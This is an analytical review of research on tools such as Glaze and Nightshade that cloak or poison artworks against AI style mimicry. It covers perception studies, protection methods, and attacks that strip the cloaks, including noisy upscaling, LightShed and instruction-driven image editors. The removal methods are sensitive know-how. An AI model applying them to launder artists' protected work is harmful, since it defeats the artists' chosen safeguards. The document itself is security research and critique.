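To choose a budget for Glaze, Shan and colleagues asked 1,156 artists how much change they would accept. Each artist saw three randomly chosen pairs of pictures, each pair an original and its cloaked version, and said whether they would post the cloaked one on their website instead of the original. At a budget of 0.05, more than 92 per cent were willing or very willing. Lowering the budget to 0.03 raised that share only to 94.3 per cent. At 0.2, where the researchers call the cloak clearly visible,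 32.8 per cent were still willing.

These answers show whether the artists would accept the cloak, not whether they could see it. An artist may notice the cloak and accept it in exchange for protection, as many of the 32.8 per cent presumably did. One participant wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80 per cent said they already protected their online work in more disruptive ways, such as adding watermarks or lowering the resolution.

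The Glaze paper concludes that 92 per cent of artists found the change small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. This matches the survey question more closely than a claim that the change is invisible would. But only four living artists supplied pictures for the tests, so nearly all the participants must have been judging somebody else's work, and they might be stricter about their own.

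To test whether a cloak is visible, researchers could show people an original and its cloaked version in random order and ask which one was altered. People who could not see the cloak would be right about half the time. Researchers could also show single pictures and ask whether each was altered, since visitors to an artist's website don't have the original for comparison. People could easily notice a cloak in the first test but miss it in the second.

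Nightshade's perturbation budget is 40 per cent higher than Glaze's, and Shan and colleagues support the phrase "visually identical" with example pictures. The 185 people in their study rated the images the poisoned models generated, not the poisoned pictures. The single-picture test is the relevant one for getting Nightshade's pictures past a company's reviewers, because they don't have the originals for comparison. The artist does, and may judge the change more harshly. Changes within the same budget may also be easier to see in some pictures than in others, because a photograph of a dog on grass hides far more than a flat-coloured drawing does.

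### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations change what people think a picture shows. They showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, and followed each picture with ten patterns of random black and white to cut short the viewer's processing of it. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

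The researchers computed the perturbations against ten ImageNet classifiers at once, hoping that they would also mislead people. In front of each classifier they added a layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They limited the changes to 32 levels out of 255, intending them to be large enough for people to notice but too small to change what the picture shows.

Participants made more mistakes when a perturbation pushed the picture towards the wrong answer. To check that added noise alone wasn't the cause, Elsayed and his co-authors also tested each perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the size and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. In a later reanalysis, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. In the cat and dog sessions, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate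 with the aligned version.

In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels for each picture. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had perturbed it towards "dog", with changes of up to 40 levels. They chose the intended label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. This is better evidence that the perturbation carries information about a particular class, because noise alone would not favour one wrong label over the other.

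The changes in the experiment were visible and the pictures were on screen for less than a tenth of a second, so the experiment doesn't show that invisible changes affect people. Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not change people's answers when they had unlimited time. They also noticed that some perturbations used dark areas, where a small change can look larger.

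### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

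- The picture really showed a cat. One version made classifiers more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
- The picture showed something else. The researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and added the same perturbation to the other after flipping it left to right.
- The picture again showed something else, such as an omelette. One version was closer to "cat" for the classifiers and the other closer to "truck". Some questions asked which looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck.

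In all three experiments, people chose slightly more often than chance the version the classifiers favoured. The average shift across the four perturbation sizes was about 3 to 7 percentage points, and larger perturbations produced larger shifts. With a perturbation of 2 levels in the third experiment, people followed the perturbation 52 per cent of the time, while a neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations followed it 85.3 per cent of the time.

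Each participant answered 96 real questions, or about 24 for each perturbation size if the sizes were equally common. Across all participants, that gives roughly 9,300 choices for perturbations of 2 levels. In that many coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from 50 per cent by only half a percentage point, so a shift of 2 points is unlikely to be luck. For one person, though, a shift of that size means following the perturbation about 12.5 times out of 24 instead of 12.

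The result shows that a change of 2 levels can affect human perception, so even very small perturbations are not strictly "imperceptible". It doesn't show that people could pick out an altered picture, because both pictures in every pair were altered. Nor does it show that they misread the picture, since participants made few mistakes when asked to name what a single picture showed, even at 16 levels.

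In a control experiment that came closer to measuring visibility, the aligned perturbation from the second experiment made the picture look more distorted than the flipped one did, although both had the same largest pixel change and Euclidean length. The researchers report that this distortion did not explain people's choices. They also found no sign that the most conspicuous perturbations, such as texture in a plain sky, had the most influence.

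The type of network used to compute the perturbation also mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like the target, people chose the one made with self-attention networks about 60 per cent of the time. The perturbations from these networks also followed the picture's edges more closely.

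Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give, but most of the images they used were obviously strange. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that this agreement is weak and partly reflects guesses from colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell nearly to chance in their controlled experiments. The omelette experiment answers part of this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, but the effect was only a few percentage points, which is still weak agreement.

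All these perturbations were computed using classifiers, whereas Glaze and Nightshade compute theirs using an image generator's encoder. It would take a separate test to show whether a dog image that Nightshade has perturbed towards a cat looks even slightly more like a cat to people.

### Placing the change where people notice it least

Most artists have little use for a protection that works only when everyone can see it, but making it fainter usually makes it weaker. This trade-off is harsher for art than for classifiers because, according to Ahn and colleagues, protecting a style takes stronger perturbations, spread over the whole picture. When they perturbed only the central or facial area of paintings, the FID between a mimic's pictures and the originals was 260, compared with 299 when they perturbed everything (higher means better protection). The mimic can learn the style from any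 areas left clean.

Impasto, their tool, therefore changes the whole picture but by different amounts in different places. It uses estimates of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect at a given spot. From these it builds a map M, with values near 1 where people notice changes easily and near 0 where they don't. The program then adds a penalty to the protection objective:

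(Σᵢ |Mᵢ · δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and p sets how heavily large changes count. If M is 0.9 in the sky and 0.3 in the foliage, a change of 2 levels in the sky costs as much as a change of 6 in the foliage.

Ahn and colleagues compared five ways of computing the map. They measured visible change with DISTS, which, like LPIPS, compares features from a neural network. A lower DISTS score means the image is closer to the original. They measured protection with FID.

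| Map | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (same limit everywhere) | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| Brightness of the area | 0.175 | 284.7 |
| Local contrast | 0.169 | 280.8 |
| Sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns | 0.172 | 273.2 |
| Spread of pixel values in each patch | 0.171 | 277.7 |
| Complexity (entropy) of each patch | 0.174 | 277.3 |

The map based on local contrast lowered DISTS by 20 per cent and FID by 6 per cent. These figures don't show that the trade-off was a good one, because the two scales aren't comparable and a uniformly weaker perturbation would also lower both. The best map varied from one artwork to another, so Impasto combines all five and adjusts their weights for each picture. It also estimates how hard the picture is to protect and sets the perturbation's strength accordingly. This approach probably helps least with flat-coloured illustrations, where the noise shows most,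 because they have few textured areas to move the change to.

Zhang and colleagues describe programs that protect faces by misleading face recognition with visible but natural-looking changes, such as make-up, instead of noise. This suits a holiday photograph better than a painting, because an artist wants people to see the painting exactly as it was made.

PATINA, the tool by Kang and colleagues, varies the strength between pictures rather than within them. In their tests of six protection methods, the same setting protected some artworks well and others badly, and artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. An artist who uses one setting for everything therefore adds too much noise to some pictures and too little to others. PATINA runs a short trial protection on the artwork. It uses the result to predict how well each method would work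 at nine strengths, from 2 to 18 levels, and picks the weakest combination predicted to be sufficient.

Protection counted as "sufficient" when five raters judged that about half of a mimic's pictures had lost the style or become too distorted to use. When the researchers scored the imitations with CSD, a measure of style similarity, sufficiently protecting 90 per cent of artworks took a mean LPIPS of 0.225 with a single setting and 0.110 with PATINA. With mean LPIPS held to 0.15, the single setting underprotected 48 per cent of the hardest quarter of artworks, and PATINA underprotected 3 per cent.

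Kang and colleagues did not ask people whether they could see the perturbations, so it is uncertain how much less viewers would notice at an LPIPS of 0.110 than at 0.225. Even 0.110 is about twice Glaze's budget, and 0.225 is above the level at which only a third of the surveyed artists would post their work. These comparisons are rough because LPIPS values depend on which network supplies the features, and Kang's group did not include Glaze among the six methods.

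## Can the perturbations be detected, removed or trained around?

A mimic can try to clean protected pictures before training on them, and a company can try to find and discard them. The developers of Glaze and Nightshade found in their own tests that neither approach worked well. Other researchers have since had more success, partly because changes faint enough for an artist to accept are also faint enough for another program to overwrite.

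### A test on ten artists

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on work by the same ten artists. Five were historical, including Albrecht Dürer, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five were living artists whose work was unlikely to appear much in the base model's training data. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, using each tool's strongest settings. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures and generated images for ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

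For comparison, the researchers made a second set of images with models fine-tuned on the artists' unprotected work. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers voted on each pair of images, one from each set, shown side by side. In one study they chose the higher-quality image, and in another they chose the one closer to the artist's style, ignoring flaws.

The success rate is the share of votes for the image that came from protected art. It would be 50 per cent if the protection had no effect, because voters could only guess, and close to zero if the protection always spoiled the imitation. Unlike in Glaze's original tests, the base model's weaknesses don't count as protection, because they affect both images in a pair.

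### Why adding noise can clean a picture

Hönig's group tried four treatments that a forger could apply before training. The simplest is to add random noise. A perturbation works because thousands of small changes push the encoder's output in the same direction, and added noise partly hides that pattern. But the model then produces noisy pictures, as the Glaze team had found.

DiffPure, a method from research on classifiers, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise swamps the perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of the pictures it was trained on. Almost all of those pictures were unprotected, so the model is unlikely to put the perturbation back.

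Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a protected picture, then runs it through a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and adds detail. The Glaze team had already tried compressing protected pictures as JPEG files before upscaling them, and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and his co-authors found that the upscaler magnified the traces of compression. They used noise instead because the upscaler was trained on noisy pictures and handles random noise much better.

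The fourth treatment, IMPRESS++, extends an earlier attack called IMPRESS. A protected picture usually looks noticeably different after passing through a generator's encoder and decoder. IMPRESS searches for a similar picture that changes little when it passes through them. The search requires the generator's parameters, whereas a forger can apply the other three treatments without them.

The table shows the success rates, averaged over the ten artists.

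| Treatment before training | Glaze: quality | Glaze: style | Mist: quality | Mist: style | Anti-DreamBooth: quality | Anti-DreamBooth: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Random noise | 29.6% | 35.4% | 21.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% | 31.2% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 26.6% | 31.0% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% | 37.4% | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.6% |
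| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 52.4% |

Noisy upscaling did best against every tool on both questions, but it still fell short of 50 per cent, most clearly for Glaze. Each figure in the table comes from 500 votes, and 500 independent coin tosses typically land within about 2 percentage points of 50 per cent. The votes aren't fully independent, since five people judged each pair, but the gap of 8 to 11 points for Glaze suggests that a little protection remained.

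Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods produce images "indistinguishable", on average, from imitations of unprotected art. The last row of the table isn't evidence that cleaning restores everything, because it describes a forger who tries all four treatments and keeps whichever image the voters liked best for each prompt. Someone who imitates unprotected art gets only one try, so 50 per cent no longer means equality. If all four images were exactly as good as the unprotected one and the voters chose at random, the best of the four would average 72 per cent. The row is still a fair picture of the threat, since a real forger can make several attempts and pick the best.

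The results also varied a lot between artists. With noisy upscaling against Glaze, the success rate for quality ranged from 12 per cent for one living artist to 56 per cent for both Hopper and the Art Nouveau illustrator Alphonse Mucha. The model copied the living artist's style badly even from unprotected work. Artists cannot check beforehand how well a tool will protect them.

Shan's group had objected that IMPRESS worked mainly on famous artists whose styles the base model already knew. This objection doesn't apply to noisy upscaling, which had nearly the same success rate for historical artists (42.2 per cent) as for living ones (43.5 per cent).

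### Weaker protection without any attack

The forger's success rate for style against Glaze was 31 per cent even when the forger did nothing to the protected pictures. Hönig and colleagues calculate from the figures in the Glaze paper that the rate should have been at most 10 per cent. They attribute the difference mostly to the fine-tuning script. On one living artist's drawings, the cloak worked when they used the script from Glaze's developers, but much less well when they used a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

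The two scripts differ in the software library, the version of Stable Diffusion and the training settings. Nobody designed the Hugging Face script to defeat Glaze, and artists can't control which script a forger uses. However, Hönig's group shows this comparison with example images instead of votes, and the 10 per cent comes from a study in which different people answered a different question, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the script.

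Hönig and colleagues relied on crowd workers because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposes flaws in protective tools. An artist might notice differences in style that a crowd worker misses, but the researchers argue that ordinary viewers are the people who buy art, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist money.

### The Glaze team's reply

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended. Hönig's group tested it on the work of one cartoon-style artist and found that its changes were more visible but that noisy upscaling still removed them. The new version of Mist resisted upscaling no better. The researchers sent their results to the developers before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1.

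In its published reply, the Glaze team confirms that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team compares the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a diffusion model fill in the holes. The model replaces the artist's pixels along with the cloak, so the more of the cloak a forger removes, the less of the style they can learn. The team found the damage worst on faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures.

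The Glaze team's first tests used its own implementation of the attack. Hönig and his co-authors then shared their code, which produced better-looking images, and the team added those results. The team says that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions but that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. The attack works best on art with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and on styles already well represented in base models, such as anime and cartoons.

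A cloak is most visible on flat colour, where it also protects least, so illustrators who work in that style get a more noticeable change and weaker protection than painters who use heavy brushwork.

The reply supports its claims about version 2.1 with examples of detailed photographs, textured art and art with smooth gradients. It gives no ratings, so readers can't use it to place version 2.1 on the scale Hönig and colleagues used for version 1.1.1.

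### Learning the perturbation from examples

Noisy upscaling alters a picture whether or not it carries a perturbation. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the perturbation itself. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so an attacker can run copies of ordinary pictures through them and learn from the difference between each original and its protected copy. Radiya-Dixit's group had also relied on public access to the protection tools in its attack on face cloaks.

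LightShed is an autoencoder that learns to ignore what a picture shows and output an estimate of the perturbation. For a clean picture, the estimate should be almost blank. LightShed measures the estimate's Shannon entropy, which is zero if all its values are the same and rises as they become more varied. If the entropy passes a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it. For example, if Nightshade raised a colour value from 120 to 126 and LightShed estimated the change as 5, subtracting it would give 121, leaving a sixth of the change.

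In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It did far better than the filters that Nightshade's developers tried. At that rate, LightShed would miss about 2 of every 10,000 Nightshade pictures in a training set, far too few to corrupt a concept.

Shan and colleagues would be content if a company discarded the pictures it detected. But LightShed also cleans the pictures, so a company could train on them instead. Although the 99.98 per cent figure applies only to Nightshade, Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze and several other tools, and that one trained model can recognise more than one kind of perturbation.

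To use LightShed, an attacker must know which tools artists are likely to use and be able to run them. The attacker doesn't need the original version of the picture being cleaned or the tools' source code, so keeping Glaze's code closed doesn't prevent the attack. The trained network might fail at first on images from a new version of Glaze, but the attacker could use that version to make new training examples.

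The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research. In a University of Cambridge statement, the researchers describe the project as a call for better tools, not an attack on the existing ones. The university says Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times in total.

### Why the patterns can be recognised

LightShed depends on regularities in how the perturbations lighten and darken pixels. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, looked for these regularities. They made three protected copies of each of nine pictures: one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They then recorded how LightShed's layers responded to all 36 images, including the originals.

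In LightShed's feature space, the versions of a picture stayed close together, so the protections had not changed how the network represented the content. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate, while the two versions processed with Glaze overlapped. A few features in the network's middle layers also responded strongly to protected pictures of every style. Each tool therefore seems to leave a similar mark on very different pictures, as one would expect if it solves the same kind of optimisation problem through the same encoder every time.

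The Davis researchers also used the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different spacing and direction. Random noise spreads its energy over all directions, but Glaze and Nightshade's changes were concentrated in the directions already strong in the picture, such as those of its main edges and shading. This concentration helps explain why people overlook the changes. On its own, it would also make them harder for a program to separate from the picture, so their regularity across pictures probably matters more for detection.

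A third part of the analysis is less convincing. The researchers blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time, measured how far the result was from the protected picture, and took the resulting maps as evidence that the perturbation depends on local content. But blacking out a pixel with a value of 150 adds about 150 to the difference, whether the cloak had changed that pixel to 148 or 152. The maps must therefore mostly show how bright each area is. The researchers acknowledge this for a plain shaded cube, where the maps for all the protections looked nearly identical.

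The researchers report that LightShed detected Nightshade 93.8 per cent of the time, Glaze 50 per cent of the time and the two together every time. These figures appear in a table of 288 artificial test images, so they don't seem to describe whole protected artworks. The researchers made the test images by adding six kinds of noise to one clean picture through six masks at eight strengths. That gives 48 images for each kind of noise, and 93.8 per cent is 45 out of 48. Many of the masks would have weakened the noise, so LightShed may well do better on pictures straight from Glaze.

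In the same test, applying both tools made the perturbation easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may be less protected. LightShed also flagged 77 per cent of the images with ordinary fine-grained random noise, which offers no protection. It raised no false alarms on clean pictures, but it might on scans of grainy film, for example.

### Asking an image editor to remove the noise

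An attacker may not even need a dedicated detector. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image editors with a short written instruction to remove the noise. They used four openly available models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and the commercial image model in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They did not adapt any of them to a particular protection.

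The open models work much like DiffPure, but on latents. The encoder discards some fine detail, the program adds noise, and the denoiser rebuilds the picture, guided by the instruction. Newer models, which have learned more about what clean pictures look like, generally removed more of the protection than older ones.

The researchers ran eight case studies on six schemes, which did not include Glaze or Nightshade. Three of the schemes are watermarks, which help identify a picture but do not interfere with training. The table shows one result for each scheme.

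| Scheme | What it is for | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Preventing style mimicry | Generated pictures with Van Gogh among CLIP's top three styles | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| UnGANable | Preventing the manipulation of faces | Reconstructed faces that match the face in the original picture | 0% | 77.8% |
| SIREN | Showing that a model was trained on someone's pictures | Generated pictures traced to the marked ones | 100% | 1.6% |
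| PRC | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

VINE resisted best, perhaps because it embeds its watermark in broad, gradual changes instead of fine detail. But much of the watermark lay near the borders, and trimming a thin strip from the edges cut detection to 6.6 per cent.

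Mist is the scheme most like Glaze. The test used 19 Van Gogh paintings. A specialised attack called INSIGHT reached only 48.2 per cent on the same measure. The 74.6 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because CLIP put Van Gogh first for only 4.1 per cent of the pictures. The comparison has no model trained on unprotected paintings, so we can't tell how much of the style came back.

Cleaning also changed the paintings considerably. Their structural similarity to the originals was 0.81 with Mist's perturbation and 0.43 after FLUX removed it. This fits the Glaze team's point that cleaning destroys some of the artist's own work. But the model trained on the cleaned paintings was much better at producing pictures that CLIP associated with Van Gogh, so what was lost does not seem essential to the style as CLIP measures it.

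Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed and noisy upscaling in a small user study. A model learned from photographs of cats through textual inversion, and participants compared the cats it generated. They preferred those based on photographs cleaned by GPT-4o in at least 87 per cent of pairs. They also judged them more fitting than cats based on unprotected photographs in more than 80 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o had evidently improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. That helps someone who wants attractive images, but it might not suit a forger who wants to copy an illustrator's linework faithfully.

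The same study found that LightShed "fails to effectively remove" Mist, since in over 85 per cent of pairs participants preferred the cats from unprotected photographs to LightShed's. But LightShed may have spoiled the pictures itself. Participants showed no significant preference for unprotected photographs over uncleaned Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have done little harm. About 20 pairs per method are too few to tell which explanation is right.

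The researchers also tried to make the perturbations survive cleaning. They put their image editor inside the program that computes UnGANable's perturbation, so that each step could take the cleaning into account. On 17 pictures whose protection the attack had previously defeated, the new perturbation survived only 17 per cent of the time. A similar attempt with SIREN failed completely. These were first attempts on two schemes, so they show that the obvious countermeasure is difficult, but they don't rule out a cloak that can survive an image editor.

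### Repairing the latent

A forger can also leave the published picture unchanged and correct the generator's internal representation of it. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation as IMPRESS, that protected pictures differ more from their reconstructions than unprotected ones do. The LPIPS difference between a picture and its reconstruction was 0.032 for unprotected photographs of faces and 0.119 for photographs protected with AdvDM.

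The method searches for a better latent than the one the encoder produces. The new latent has to decode into something close to the published picture, and the denoiser has to be able to predict noise added to it accurately. Most protections make that prediction less accurate, so restoring the accuracy removes much of their effect. Because the search can blur the picture, a second stage decodes the latent, moves every colour value back to within a small distance of its value in the published picture, and encodes the result again.

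The attacker needs an open generator, but doesn't need to know which protection the owner used. Xu and colleagues tested the method on five protections, again without Glaze or Nightshade. SimAC and DisDiff are later variants of the denoiser attack in AdvDM. The table gives the FID between real photographs of faces and the images that a DreamBooth model generated. Higher values mean more disruption, and the value for unprotected photographs was 172.

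| Protection | Left in place | After adding random noise | After latent optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 364 | 187 | 168 |
| SimAC | 307 | 182 | 170 |
| AdvDM | 237 | 207 | 181 |
| PhotoGuard | 210 | 178 | 172 |
| DisDiff | 175 | 177 | 166 |

Latent optimisation brought the FID close to the unprotected level or slightly below it. Simple random noise achieved most of the same reduction, removing over 90 per cent of the FID increase caused by Anti-DreamBooth. DisDiff hardly disrupted DreamBooth, so there was little for either method to remove.

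The recovery was less complete on other measures. A face-recognition network scored the similarity between generated faces and the real person at 0.47 for unprotected photographs, 0.25 for those protected with AdvDM, and 0.37 after latent optimisation. With textual inversion, latent optimisation removed slightly less than half of the FID increase that AdvDM caused on faces.

Xu's group used only automatic scores. In Hönig's user study, random noise was fairly weak against Anti-DreamBooth, with success rates of 21 per cent for quality and 31 per cent for style. The tasks differed, but FID may also miss flaws that people notice. Latent optimisation seems to remove much of these protections, but it may not make a protected photograph as useful as an unprotected one.

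### Deterrent or false security?

Hönig and colleagues argue that tools like Glaze can leave artists worse off than no protection. An artist who trusts the cloak may publish work that she would otherwise have kept offline, and the cloak also lowers the quality of her images. The LightShed team similarly writes in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

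The Glaze team argues that a protection can be worth having even if it doesn't last forever. It points to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people find useful although attackers regularly get past them. It adds that most artists know the contest is ongoing and will update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

Cloaking a picture again is only partly like updating a virus scanner. The update protects a computer from then on, including the files already stored on it, but a new cloak doesn't protect copies that a scraper saved earlier. The person training the model acts after the artist and can still use those copies.

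How much a cloak hinders copying depends on who is copying. A mimic needs about 20 pictures, and the treatments that worked best use free programs or an ordinary image editor, so treating the pictures adds perhaps an afternoon of work. Some mimics won't bother, or won't know that the pictures are cloaked. Glaze still had some effect against such mimics in Hönig's test, where mimicry's success rates were 22 and 31 per cent instead of 50, even with the script less favourable to Glaze.

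Cleaning every picture would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of them. At one second per picture, 600 million pictures would take about 167,000 GPU hours, more than it took to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. But a reliable detector would let the company clean or discard only the protected pictures, which are probably a tiny share of the total. LightShed therefore weakens the deterrent argument for Nightshade more than noisy upscaling does, unless artists only want their pictures left out of training.

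Whether the tools create false security depends on what artists would do without them. An illustrator who has to post her portfolio to find work will post it anyway, and a partial cloak only takes some computing time and slightly reduces image quality. Someone who publishes a private series only because Glaze seems to make it safe takes a risk she would otherwise have avoided. Neither Hönig's paper nor the Glaze team's reply measures how many artists are in each position. Researchers could ask Glaze users what they have published since they started using it, and whether they would have published it without a cloak.

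## Do they affect the image generators in use in 2026?

Most of the evidence on Glaze and Nightshade comes from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023. Many newer generators have a different architecture, and some can copy from a single picture without any fine-tuning. Companies have also changed how they prepare training data for base models. There seems to be no published test of the released Glaze program on these newer generators, so the evidence has to come from tests of similar protections.

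### Diffusion transformers and token generators

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 2 and XL is a U-Net, a network that passes small filters over the latent at several resolutions and takes in the prompt through cross-attention. FLUX, Qwen-Image and many other recent generators instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It puts these tokens in one sequence with the prompt's tokens, and every layer applies attention, the mechanism behind cross-attention, between all of them.

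Many of these models also learn from a different error, in a method called flow matching. The training program mixes the latent z with noise n,

zₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · n

and training reduces the average of

‖(n − z) − v̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where c is the prompt and v̂ is the network's prediction of the direction from the picture to the noise. The older models predict only n. The encoders have changed too. Those of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 store 16 numbers for each position in the latent instead of 4, so they can keep more detail.

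Kang and colleagues write that protections are hard to transfer between U-Net models and the newer generators, because both the architecture and the training signal differ. Their explanation applies most directly to attacks such as AdvDM, which raise the denoiser's error. Glaze and Nightshade never run the denoiser when they search for a perturbation, so the new encoder is probably a bigger obstacle for them. A perturbation that makes one encoder represent a charcoal portrait as close to Pollock's style may not have that effect on another encoder.

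Some generators have no denoiser. They use an encoder like the VQ-VAE in the Glaze tests and predict its list entries one after another, or one resolution at a time. A cloak has to change which entry is nearest to the encoder's output. If two entries have the values 2 and 6 and the output is 3, moving it to 3.9 still gives the entry 2, but moving it to 4.1 gives 6. DALL-E-mega, on which Glaze did well in its original tests, was an early generator of this kind, though its poor drawing inflated the ratings. There seems to be no published test of cloaks on current generators of this type.

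### New protections for style

Two recent tools against style mimicry still target the older models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the perturbations for *StyleGuard* on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and tested them on versions 2.1 and XL. Earlier research had linked the mean and variance of a picture's features to its style. StyleGuard shifts both away from the original's values and towards those of pictures in another style. It also raises the denoiser's error, as Anti-DreamBooth does. Finally, it raises the error of the diffusion models that a forger might use to clean the picture, so that cleaning is more likely to amplify the perturbation than to remove it.

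The researchers fine-tuned models on ten works by each of 40 artists and limited StyleGuard's changes to 8 levels. They compared pictures generated after fine-tuning on protected art with those generated after fine-tuning on clean art. The table gives their DreamBooth results, where higher FID and lower precision mean stronger protection.

| Protection | No cleaning: FID | Precision | Noisy upscaling: FID | Precision |
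|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 234 | 0.60 | 237 | 0.60 |
| Glaze | 334 | 0.15 | 313 | 0.60 |
| Mist | 383 | 0.00 | 257 | 0.45 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 327 | 0.05 | 293 | 0.50 |
| StyleGuard | 429 | 0.00 | 402 | 0.00 |

After noisy upscaling, precision was the same for Glazed art as for unprotected art, though FID was still higher. StyleGuard lost almost none of its protection, even though the test used a different upscaler from the one its developers had used to compute the perturbation. The developers concede that it works less well against commercial upscalers and against LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. With LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1, precision rose to 0.16, compared with 0.75 for clean art. Protecting a picture took about 20 minutes, and the developers used eight graphics cards, which few artists have.

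Kang's group tested StyleGuard and two older methods against noisy upscaling and got much weaker results. Even with changes of up to 18 levels, the best single method sufficiently protected only 54 per cent of artworks. This suggests that the StyleGuard figures depend heavily on the set-up, but it doesn't refute them, because Kang's group used different settings and probably a different upscaler.

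*StyleProtect* (2025), presented at a workshop of the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 both to compute the perturbation and to test it. It reports that its method protects style better than the others it compares, on two automatic measures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL have encoders closely related to that of version 1.5, so success on them is limited evidence that a perturbation transfers to other models. Kang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to FLUX and Qwen-Image.

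### Predicting how well one artwork will be protected

Average protection is a poor guide to how well a particular picture is protected. In the tests by Kang's group, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on the same artwork. An artist could measure the protection of each picture by fine-tuning a model on the cloaked version, but this takes a graphics card and more computation than the cloaking. PATINA, the group's tool for choosing a protection, therefore includes a program that predicts the result.

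The data came from 200 WikiArt paintings and 100 pictures from two collections of style images, including modern digital art. The researchers protected each one with six methods at nine strengths and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each protected picture separately. They scored protection as

s = (Sₒ − Sₚ) / (Sₒ − S_b)

where S is the average style similarity between 20 generated pictures and the artwork. The model has been fine-tuned on the original for Sₒ, on the protected version for Sₚ, and not at all for S_b. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the protection has removed half of what fine-tuning added. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.

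The predictor is a set of decision trees. It uses measurements of the artwork (such as its texture and colour), a record of how the search for the perturbation went, and the responses of existing models to the protected picture. It doesn't train a generator. The table shows its accuracy when CSD measures style similarity. A false pass is an artwork that the predictor wrongly expects to be sufficiently protected.

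| Way of predicting | Typical error in the score | False passes | Cost, relative to one fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the method and strength | 0.213 | 19.2% | 0 |
| PATINA's predictor | 0.166 | 12.8% | 0.12 |
| One actual fine-tuning | 0.153 | 9.5% | 1 |

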